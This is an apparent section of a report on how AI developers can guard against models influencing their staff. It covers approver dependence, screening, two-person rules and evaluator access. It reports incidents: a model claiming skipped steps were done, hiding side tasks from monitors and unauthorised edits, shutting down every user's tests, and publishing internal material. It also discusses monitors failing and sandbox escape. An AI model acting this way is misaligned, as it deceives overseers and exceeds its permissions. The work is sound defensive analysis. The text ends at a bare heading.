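Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have a standard way to adjust for dependence between failures. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives it as a single formula. If the first action has failed, the chance that the next one fails is c + (1 − c) × p, where p is the next action's chance of failing if the two are independent and c is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. When two people have the same p, c equals the correlation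 between their failures. If c is 0.1 and p is 1% for both approvers, the second fails 10.9% of the time when the first has failed. The chance that both fail is then about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

| Assumed correlation | Both fail, if each person's chance is 1% (assumed) | Both fail, if each person's chance is 0.1% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
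| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

The rarer influence is, the more a small correlation between approvers matters. If two approvers each have a 0.1% chance of being influenced, a correlation of 0.1 makes it about a hundred times more likely that both are influenced than if they were independent. With a correlation of c, adding a second approver can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1 ÷ c, so a correlation of 0.1 limits the reduction to a factor of ten, however resistant each person is.

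Nuclear engineers have had trouble finding the right value for c. Yang and Park point out that the method's three intermediate levels (5%, 14.3% and 50%) have had no documented basis for over forty years. Their preliminary estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100%. But each comes from 12 to 16 trials and concerns two actions by the same person, so the 0.1 for two approvers remains an assumption.

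There are good reasons to think the correlation between employees' errors is above zero. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) identifies the main cause of linked errors as a shared wrong understanding of the situation, which can persist even when a different crew takes over. A colleague may well catch an engineer's typing error, but if the engineer has accepted a model's false account of a change and the approver asks the same model to explain the change, both may make the same mistake. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has similarly found that failures with a common cause often contribute substantially to the risk from a fault in equipment that has backups.

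Whaley and Kelly think good new information breaks the link if it changes how the person understands the situation. An approver who reads a log the model did not write is therefore a better safeguard than one who reads the model's summary again.

The figures in the table are also for one fixed pair of people. If any two of 200 employees can approve an action together, and influenced employees can find each other, the company needs to calculate the chance that at least two of the 200 are influenced. If each employee has a 1% chance of being influenced, that chance is 60% even if they respond independently, compared with 87% for at least one. If each has a 1 in 20,000 chance, requiring two people cuts the chance from 1% to about 0.005%. A two-person rule therefore helps most when influence is already rare, and its value depends on who chooses the approver.

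### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A sceptical reviewer could object that nobody knows p or c, and that putting guesses into a formula only makes them look scientific. That is a fair objection to any safety case that reports a total risk of, say, 0.3% as though someone had measured it. It is also a reason to state a range and to show which input would have to be wrong for the conclusion to change.

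But several conclusions don't depend on knowing p, the chance that any one person is influenced. While the total risk is small, halving the number of well-placed people who are about equally susceptible roughly halves it, whether p is one in a hundred or one in a million, and the company can count those people exactly. A limit of 0.1% per person guarantees that the chance of at least one being influenced is below 1% only if there are at most ten of them. A study that finds no influence in a few hundred participants can't support a strong claim about hundreds of staff, because at 99% confidence the true rate could still be around 1%.

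The limit on the benefit of a second approver also holds for every value of p. So even a reviewer who doesn't know how susceptible staff are can reject a safety case that multiplies two approvers' small chances of being influenced without giving a reason to think the approvers are independent.

These sums give the chance that a well-placed employee is influenced. The chance that this leads to a catastrophe is lower, because the employee may change their mind, make a mistake or be blocked by another safeguard. A company writing a safety case can multiply by the chance that the remaining steps succeed, if it has evidence for that chance. If it is making an inability argument, it can't also multiply by a small chance that the model tries to influence staff, because that argument assumes the model will try.

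### When an inability argument can still hold

For some actions, a developer can still argue that the model is unable to influence the relevant staff. This is easiest when very few people can take the action. If only ten employees can start a bulk transfer of weights, 4,603 clean trials are enough for 99% confidence that the total risk is below 1%. This assumes that each trial measures a person's chance of being influenced over the whole period of use, and that the participants are at least as susceptible as those ten employees.

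With more people, the developer needs some reason beyond the trials to think that the model cannot bring about the action. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes similar reasoning for software, in which careful checks give some confidence that a program has no faults, which in turn supports a prediction that it will run without failure.

Suppose reviewers are 90% confident before testing that the model can't get any employee to take the action, and they assume nothing about its chance of influencing each person if it can. They then need about 700 clean trials to bring the chance that it influences at least one of 200 people below 1%. If they start out 50% confident, they need about 5,500, and with the uniform prior they need about 19,800.

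The calculated chance therefore depends mostly on the initial confidence, and a reviewer should ask where that confidence came from. An initial confidence of 90% might be defensible when the act is sending the weights to a stranger, but it would be very hard to justify when the act is approving a harmful change that the model has misdescribed. The developer also can't use the same clean trials both to justify the initial confidence and to increase it.

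The conclusion also holds only while the conditions behind it stay the same. If the company gives 40 people a permission that ten used to have, the upper limit on the risk rises from about 1% to about 4%, even though the model is the same. A new version of the model needs its own trials.

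## Screening staff before giving them access

Screening aims to keep people who are more susceptible to influence out of sensitive jobs. The screening AI companies already do for spies and thieves offers little protection against most kinds of influence by a model, though someone writing a safety case may want to count it.

### What companies do already

Companies publish little about how they vet staff. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that large developers such as Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, but a former Justice Department official said that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". By then, OpenAI was advertising for an investigator who would combine data from several sources to detect insider threats (MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers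 from inside*). By July 2025 it had added fingerprint scans and "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it (City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*).

These restrictions seem to have covered some projects much better than others. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that its shared repository does not contain model weights (UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*). Both accounts could be true, so a reviewer should ask which projects the restrictions cover.

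Staff also receive training. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, describes sessions in which OpenAI warns employees about bribes, seduction and a friendly stranger at a playground who asks about their work. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. In all these scenarios the danger comes from another person, so the training does not necessarily teach employees to distrust an AI assistant that has fixed their code for months.

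OpenAI announced several changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but they mostly concern models. In August it said that safety teams should receive an alert within 30 minutes when monitoring detects worrying activity, and that some models would have less internet access (Mint's *When AI goes rogue*). By November it was monitoring all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August, but none of these measures changes how OpenAI vets staff.

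In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is illegal recording, not theft of secrets or work for a foreign government, and his lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that the usual approach is to verify people's identity and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but his point applies strongly to influence by a model, which normally begins after someone is hired.

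A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form voluntary partnerships with AI companies within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help on offer. Government vetters would presumably help most with threats from foreign intelligence services, which they know a great deal about.

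Companies will also have to screen more outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Evaluators with that much access need the same screening as employees. For outside evaluators in general, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends the least access that the work requires, for a limited time. A time limit ends a person's access even if the company has misjudged them.

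### Insiders in the security standards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that ASL-3, the security standard for the company's most capable models in February 2026, is meant to protect model weights against unsophisticated insiders and most attackers without state backing. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has access to the weights or can request it, because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic applies controls to these people but does not claim that the controls would stop them.

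The best-known recommendations on this subject are in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, a US research organisation. The report lists bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired by the company among the ways to obtain weights. It advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up an insider threat programme. A major advantage of the first two measures is that they don't require anyone to judge a person's character.

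RAND also defined five security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) quotes the description of the third level as a system that can "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and judges that leading AI companies are broadly at that level. It urges them to move to the fourth level or higher, starting with the models they use internally. The fourth level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The paper also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat.

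RAND's level three and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse, but ASL-3 makes an exception for some insiders and RAND's level does not. A reviewer who reads that companies are near level three therefore can't assume that Anthropic is protected against an engineer with standing access to weights.

The same article mentions that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Vetting the contractor's staff would not have revealed anything about that group.

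### Why an influenced employee can pass

The US government's criteria for security clearances, in force since 2017, include foreign influence, money problems, drug use, criminal conduct and dishonesty. Vetting of this kind looks for reasons an employee might betray an employer, or for weaknesses an outsider could exploit. It should also help against bribes and threats from a model, because an employee with no debts or damaging secrets has less reason to give in to either.

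Screening helps much less against deception, because even an honest, solvent and loyal engineer may approve a harmful change if the model misdescribes it.

A model can persuade someone to help it after she has passed screening. Suppose an engineer answers every question truthfully and passes every check in January. In March she starts working with a new model, and by June she believes that it suffers and that helping it escape is right. The investigators made no mistake in January because, unlike a foreign agent, she had nothing to hide when they interviewed her.

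Blake Lemoine's dispute with Google shows how little a conventional check might reveal. The useful warning was what he told Google himself, and the published accounts do not involve debt, coercion or a foreign government.

Delaney and colleagues include "misguided ideological motivations" among the reasons an insider might turn against a company, and they accept that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk. In a safety case, a company can reasonably claim that vetting makes bribery and blackmail less likely to work, but it should assume that vetting gives almost no protection against deception and very little against persuasion.

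### The nuclear comparison

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program is for people who could cause a catastrophe through bad judgment as well as bad intentions. It covers those who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the largest and most dangerous category of nuclear material, those who guard or transport either, and some others whose position could seriously affect national security. Inclusion depends on the job, so a technician and a senior scientist may both need certification.

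Certification lasts a year. Each year the person's supervisor reviews their reliability, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, security officials review their file, and a manager considers all the results together. A psychologist interviews certified staff annually and gives them written tests less often. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. They must report conditions that could affect their own reliability, and worrying behaviour by certified colleagues.

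A supervisor who has a reasonable concern about someone must take them off sensitive duties immediately. Under the rules, this removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. Officials then investigate and either restore the person's duties or begin a formal process, in which the person can contest the decision at a hearing. A supervisor who would hesitate to accuse a colleague of disloyalty may still be willing to reassign them temporarily.

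| Nuclear programme | What an AI company could do |
|---|---|
| Covers everyone in a listed job | Cover everyone who can take a listed action, including those who can request access |
| Repeats the full review every year | Repeat a shorter review when the person's permissions or the model change |
| Combines the views of a supervisor, medical staff and security officials | Combine the views of a manager, a security officer and someone outside the team |
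| Removes people from duty at once without a finding of fault | Suspend sensitive permissions while pay, title and ordinary work continue |
| Tests for drugs, alcohol and illness | Little equivalent, since a persuaded employee may be sober and healthy |

The last row shows the most serious difference. The nuclear programme looks mainly for impaired judgment, and it can draw on medical knowledge about illness and addiction. No comparable knowledge exists about how someone behaves after a model has persuaded them to break a rule.

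Unlike plutonium, an AI model could also make the people who work with it less reliable by persuading them, and it could detect which of them are unhappy. It might even help write the performance reviews used to assess them. Any company that copied the nuclear programme would have to write those reviews without the model.

The nuclear programme also has legal authority over its participants that an ordinary AI company lacks over its engineers. Federal regulations require the programme, and its participants hold security clearances. Although the programme has been used for a long time, the events it guards against are so rare that its record does not show how much harm it has prevented.

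### The arithmetic of rare traits

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, explains why screening for a rare kind of person goes wrong even if the test is fairly good. Its example has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and an examiner who chooses how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest staff who fail | Honest staff who pass |
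|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Avoid most false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, but only about one in 200 of them is a spy, because the test fails 16% of honest staff and there are 999 honest employees for every spy. With the second, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for security screening of federal employees.

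Suppose a company had an equally accurate test of susceptibility to influence by a model, perhaps an interview or an analysis of how staff talk to the model, and gave it to 200 people with access to weights, only one of whom was highly susceptible. At the first setting, the test would have an 80% chance of flagging that person but would also flag about 32 others. At the second, it would flag fewer than one other person on average but would have only a 20% chance of flagging the highly susceptible person.

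However, a test far too crude to justify an accusation could still reduce the risk. In the earlier invented example, one of 200 employees accounted for nearly all of a total risk of 5.2%. If the company moved everyone flagged by the first setting to less sensitive work, without replacing them, the total would fall to about 1.2%. With the second setting, it would fall only to about 4.2%. Whether the larger reduction is worthwhile depends on whether the company can spare the 32 people the first setting flags, a sixth of the team, and on how it treats them. Investigating them as suspected spies could ruin their careers, while quietly changing their permissions might do them little harm.

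These calculations assume that such a test exists, which is the hardest part. To validate one, researchers would need people who are known to have given in to a model, and there are hardly any. They could give the test to participants before a study of influence and see whether it predicts who complies. But if one participant in a thousand complies, even a study with 4,603 people should produce only about five cases, too few to show that the test works. Using an easier harmful action would produce more cases, but the behaviour measured would be less like the behaviour that matters.

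Until somebody validates a test, a company should not exclude people based on a personality score, or claim in a safety case that its remaining staff are unusually resistant to influence.

### Legal limits

Much of what a security team might want to try is illegal or legally risky.

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar lie detectors on applicants or staff. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if it reasonably suspects that person and meets other strict conditions. The Act also exempts governments and some national security contractors, but building powerful models does not by itself make a company such a contractor.

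Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask medical questions before making a job offer. Between the offer and the first day of work, it may ask them if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. After that, medical questions and examinations must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A psychological test counts as a medical examination if it can reveal a mental disorder. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, was a medical examination, even though the employer said it used the test to measure personality. A company could more safely ask employees how they would respond to a strange request from a model than whether they have ever been depressed or delusional.

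Europe's General Data Protection Regulation complicates screening because it gives special protection to information about health and about political, religious or philosophical beliefs. The belief that AI systems deserve moral consideration may well count as philosophical, so a company would need a specific legal ground to record which engineers hold it. Consent is a weak ground because employees may not feel free to refuse. A truly anonymous survey avoids most of this problem, but it can't be used to decide who gets access. The regulation also restricts the use of criminal records, and national laws add further rules for employers.

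Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to European Commission guidelines, the ban applies to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so a company could not judge an employee's attachment to a model from their tone of voice. Software that looks for signs of attachment in the text of employees' chats would probably fall outside the ban, but it would still process sensitive personal data, and the Act sets separate requirements for high-risk systems that monitor workers.

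A company might argue that looking for influenced employees falls under the safety exception. The Commission interprets that exception narrowly, as protecting life and health but not property against theft, so it probably doesn't apply if the company only fears losing its weights. The company has a better argument if it fears that a stolen model will kill people, but it should not base its screening on an argument that courts have not accepted.

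### Fairness, privacy and silence

Screening by nationality has attracted the most public attention. Mint's *AI national security threat* reported that, after the arrest at OpenAI, an advocacy group called Humans First argued that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Nationality does not indicate whether a model could influence someone, even if it helps screen for risks from foreign governments. City AM noted fears of xenophobia in high-trust roles, in an industry where much of the technical talent is of Asian descent. US law also restricts discrimination by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship.

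Such a restriction can change a workforce abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the original version of that article, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that vetting based on risk would protect national security while letting companies recruit the best researchers from abroad. Risk-based vetting would also avoid removing many experienced reviewers at once, which would leave the rest to approve more of the model's work.

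Vetting also creates dangerous records, because a file listing an employee's debts, illnesses and private fears would help a model manipulate that employee. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged in October had used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Whether or not the charge succeeds, such tools can evidently reach sensitive information about staff. A company should keep vetting files on systems that no model can search and should not have a model summarise them, though it is even safer to collect less information.

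Screening can also discourage staff from reporting problems. An employee will probably not say that a model's arguments have begun to trouble her, or that it has threatened her with exposure, if she expects to lose her job for it. Three researchers who said in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired them wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work" (AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to*). This is their account, and it isn't about screening, but staff who believe it may be slower to report anything awkward. A company could make matters worse by treating concern about AI as a sign of susceptibility, because many of the people most likely to notice a misaligned model have such concerns.

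### One check, repeated checks and stepping back

A single check at hiring is cheap and intrudes on people only once. It can reveal an existing debt or a false CV, but not a belief that an employee acquires later or how they will respond to a model that does not exist yet.

Repeated checks can find changes, but they also repeat the test's errors. If the imagined test gave independent results each year, five years of testing at the stricter setting would find about 67% of susceptible people and wrongly flag about 2% of the others, compared with about 58% wrongly flagged at the more sensitive setting. But the results would not be independent, because a test that misclassifies someone once will probably do so again. This makes five years of clean results much less reassuring than they look.

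It would also make more sense to time checks around events than to hold them once a year. Staff may use a new model for only a few weeks before its release, and an annual review could easily miss that period. The company could instead hold a short conversation when someone gains access to weights, a few weeks after a much more capable model arrives, and after a stressful launch. The interviewer could ask whether the model has requested anything unusual, which of its claims the employee could not check, and whether the employee has felt pressure to make an exception to a rule. These questions are about events at work, so they are less intrusive than a personality test and give the company something to investigate.

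Voluntary withdrawal lets an employee give up a sensitive permission for a while without telling their manager why. It suits people who know that something is wrong, such as those who are exhausted, uncomfortably attached to a model or facing a threat. It can also weaken blackmail, because a model that threatens to reveal an employee's mistake has less power if the employee can report the mistake to a confidential adviser and keep their job. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working for staff in safety, security and threat intelligence teams, and such support could usefully extend to everyone with access to weights.

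It won't help with an employee who accepts a false account of a test, because they don't know they need to step back. It also won't help much with someone who sincerely believes the model is right and may want to keep their access for that reason. In these cases, the company depends on a colleague or manager noticing, and on the power to suspend access without proving misconduct.

Withdrawal must also be easy in practice. If only one person can approve a release, that person can't step aside in launch week, so each sensitive role needs a trained deputy. Stepping back should not hurt an employee's pay or promotion, and someone other than their manager should handle the request. The company can count how often people step back, and if none of 200 people does so in a year of launches and deadlines, they are probably afraid to.

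## Working rules that limit what one influenced employee can do

Screening will miss some people a model could influence, so a company also needs rules that limit how much harm any one employee can do. Companies have already adopted several such rules, mostly to stop spies and faulty code, so there is little evidence of how well the rules work against influence by a model.

### Checking a model before staff can use it

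A company can test a new model before giving staff access, which keeps a badly misaligned model from reaching hundreds of people on its first day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a check. Anthropic had given staff earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable, Anthropic kept it out of internal tools in which it could act on its own, such as Claude Code, for 24 hours while only a small group tested it.

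During that day, people from several teams, including security, ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's own use of coding agents, checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose, and pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, which it refused to do. They found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals. However, the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, and it was better than its predecessor at hiding side tasks from a monitor. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation, and staff got access to the model on 24 February 2026.

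The check missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. One version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single test, shut down similar tests belonging to every user. In a few rare cases, a version tried to hide what it had done, for example by keeping unauthorised edits out of a project's change history. Anthropic says the worst behaviours are rare and tend to appear in long working sessions, which its automated tests imitate badly. It adds that the one-day limit focused attention on the most blatant failures. It still thinks the check was worth having and plans to repeat it.

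Another limitation is that the check was designed to prevent damage to internal systems, not to protect staff from influence. None of the assessments Anthropic lists measured how well the model could persuade or deceive a real person. A good test of that takes weeks, too long for a one-day check. A company could run the longer test on an earlier version of the model while training continues, then use the short check to see whether the final version behaves differently.

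A one-day delay is only about 2% of the six weeks between the internal release of Mythos Preview and its announcement. A delay of several weeks would be a much greater burden, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to shorten it. The safety case should therefore state what happens if the time runs out before the tests are finished, and the safest default is to keep the model closed.

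### Widening access in steps

Even after checking a model, a company can open it to a few people at a time, so that problems appear while few are exposed. Mythos Preview went from a small testing group to staff in general and then to a limited set of outside partners. Stix and colleagues recommend access tiers based on need and possibly on security clearance. They also recommend documenting the model's capabilities and safety measures before internal use begins.

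The first employees to use a new model need to use it in varied ways, but giving it to people with more leverage increases the risk from influence. Anthropic found that a small group of testers can't produce the variety of situations that a whole company does. The best early group would be people who do varied work but can't do much damage if influenced, such as product engineers without access to the weights. Administrators and people who decide on releases would get the model last. This may reverse current practice, if the people with the widest permissions tend to try new models first.

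Adding a new tool should count as a step too, even if nobody new gets access. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to write flawed code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect the problem, but its monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. Anthropic points out that such a model would do no harm the way staff currently use its models, but might if a new tool changed how they work. A model that behaves well in short conversations may also behave differently once it can remember an employee for months. A company should repeat its checks before adding long-term memory or access to internal messages.

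Gradual access slows the teams that have to wait, and people find ways around it. An engineer without access may ask a colleague to run requests for her. She then reads the model's answers, but the usage logs show only the colleague's name.

### Two people for weights and training

Under a two-person rule, an employee whom a model has bribed, frightened or persuaded cannot act alone. At Anthropic, the rule applies to requests for access to weights, but a model may influence someone after their access has been approved. A stricter rule would also cover specific actions, such as copying weights out of approved systems, changing the data or rewards in a large training run, or exempting a machine from monitoring.

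Anthropic combines its rule with technical limits. People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which hinders a thief with stolen credentials but not an influenced employee, who can log in as usual. A limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems hinders both, because the weights take up several terabytes and a slow transfer gives others time to notice. Anthropic still rates its weight security and related safeguards as only a weak reason to think Mythos Preview could not copy itself out and operate independently.

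Code that affects training needs similar protection. Besides human review, Anthropic has a Claude model check whether the stated purpose of a change matches its actual effects. This check is useful because a deceived engineer approves a change after believing a false description of it. But the reviewing model was Opus 4.6, which is closely related to the model that may have written the change, so a safety case should not count it as the second person. Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security rules, such as whether two machines that should be isolated can exchange traffic. These tests provide more independent evidence because their results don't depend on how anyone described the change.

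Two-person rules slow work down, especially at night, and need enough qualified approvers. They fail when both people share a mistaken belief, and when approvers stop reading what they approve. If nobody has rejected any of the last thousand requests, the company could insert a few faulty requests to see whether anyone notices. If one person can bypass the rule in an emergency, a model only has to convince that person that an emergency exists. A company can reduce this risk by allowing one person to shut a model down but never to loosen its restrictions.

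### Separating those who judge a model from those who depend on it

Someone who needs a model to meet a deadline should not decide whether it is safe. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, divided these roles. According to CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023), a dedicated team scored each model's risks, company leaders decided on release, and the board could reverse their decision. The framework allowed release only if the score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

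Such an arrangement can be fragile. A month earlier, OpenAI's board had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days and the board's membership changed. The dispute was not a vote on releasing a model, but directors may hesitate to overrule a chief executive if they expect to lose their seats for it.

Stix and colleagues propose that a team enforce the rules for internal use day to day and that a separate board supervise decisions. Anthropic says its internal Stress-Testing Team can read the passages removed from the public version of the company's risk assessment and comment on whether removing them was appropriate. But in the 24-hour check, the recommendation went to research leaders, whose own departments stood to gain from using Mythos Preview.

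Complete separation is impractical, because the people who work with a model know it best, and nearly everyone at an AI company uses some model. A more realistic rule is that users supply evidence and people who have not used the new model make the decision. A few reviewers could use only an older model, or none, until the assessment is over. They would work more slowly, and some would resent the restriction, just as some programmers in METR's second productivity study declined to work without AI.

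The arrangement fails if the reviewers' pay or promotion depends on someone who wants to launch the model. It also fails if the people who decide can ignore the reviewers, as OpenAI did with the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off.

### Evidence the model did not write

Independent reviewers are of little use if everything they read comes from the model they are judging. In a case for releasing a model or giving it more access, every claim in the model's favour should therefore have some support that the model did not produce.

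A company can come to depend on a model's analysis for good reasons. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain models during training and testing. It therefore expects that Mythos Preview would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out, unless it had consistently held back when searching for weaknesses. A model this good at hacking will find weaknesses that people miss, and the company can verify each one, but it can't verify in the same way that no others exist. A reasonable version of the rule would let the company use any weakness the model reports but not rely on the model's assurance that there are no more.

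Anthropic's checks on the Claude models that graded Mythos Preview were partly independent of those models. Its researchers chose a substantial minority of the transcripts they read by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They also ran a few small tests in which a misaligned model acting as a monitor might deliberately overlook another copy's bad behaviour. They saw nothing concerning, but Anthropic says the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. An older grader helps only if it reports honestly on related models, and some Claude models did not do so in the tests by Lynch and colleagues.

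Outside investigators can also end up relying on AI agents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

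A disclosure rule should require the safety case to state, for each important finding, which model did which part of the work, what raw material a person read and how that person chose it. The safety case should also disclose any part the model played in drafting the text. A general statement that AI tools helped prepare the document would not let a reviewer judge any particular finding.

The main drawback of these rules is that they take up researchers' time, and a complete ban on analysis by models would leave much of the material unread. Employees may also fail to disclose a model's writing through carelessness, for example by pasting in a paragraph and forgetting where it came from. Drafting in a system that records which passages a model wrote or edited would help.

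### Training staff and giving them somewhere to report

Dassanayake and colleagues use "fortification" to mean strengthening people and systems against manipulation. They combine it with monitoring conversations for signs of manipulation and with controls on what information passes between models and employees and how it is presented. For example, a company could hide reviewers' names from an agent that doesn't need to know them.

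Training would be most useful if it taught staff specific actions to take. An employee who receives a threat should know whom to call, and one who reads an agent's account of a failed test should know where to find the original log. It would also help to give staff a short list of model requests that they should always report, whatever reason the model gives, such as a request to exempt a machine from monitoring. Then they wouldn't have to judge whether the model was manipulating them.

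There is little direct evidence that such training works. A company could find out by training half its staff first and comparing the two halves in a harmless exercise. It should also measure whether training makes people too suspicious, because an overly suspicious engineer might dismiss a model's warning about a real security hole.

When an employee resists a model's attempt to influence them, this protects other employees only if somebody hears about it, so staff need an easy way to report such attempts. The report should include the conversation and go to people rather than to a model. Someone who has already acted on the model's influence should be able to report it promptly without being punished, because an early report may let the company undo the harm.

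Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an attempt at influence may look like such a failure, for instance a single odd message to one employee. Someone should therefore compare reports from different teams. Anthropic also says it has not evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models and that they may miss subtle cases.

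Neither training nor a reporting channel helps much with an employee who believes a false account.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outsiders may notice something that a whole team has come to accept, because they have not spent months with the model and their careers don't depend on its launch. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

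On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms from the evaluators' side.

| Organisation | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during internal use; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
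| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation; six weeks | Only agreed models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give evaluators access that includes unreleased models and training data. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how any removal affects its conclusions. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

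The outside evaluators at OpenAI have much less access than an employee. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan to study how test results affect release decisions in early 2027. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions, and Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI.

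The limits on interviews matter most for assessing influence over staff. To find out whether a model has influenced a team, an evaluator needs to talk to people the company did not choose, since an influenced manager might help choose the interviewees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI against false rumours, but an employee's impression that colleagues have grown too trusting of a model is hard for either company to confirm.

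Funding is another difficulty. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would pay for embedded evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access, and tokens for running models. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill for its next project may soften its criticism. Embedded evaluators also use AI models, so the company should apply its rules on evidence to their work.

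The pilots are too new to show whether embedded evaluators prevent harm. A safety case can cite an embedded evaluator as independent support only for the questions that evaluator was free to examine.

### Judging the action, not the belief

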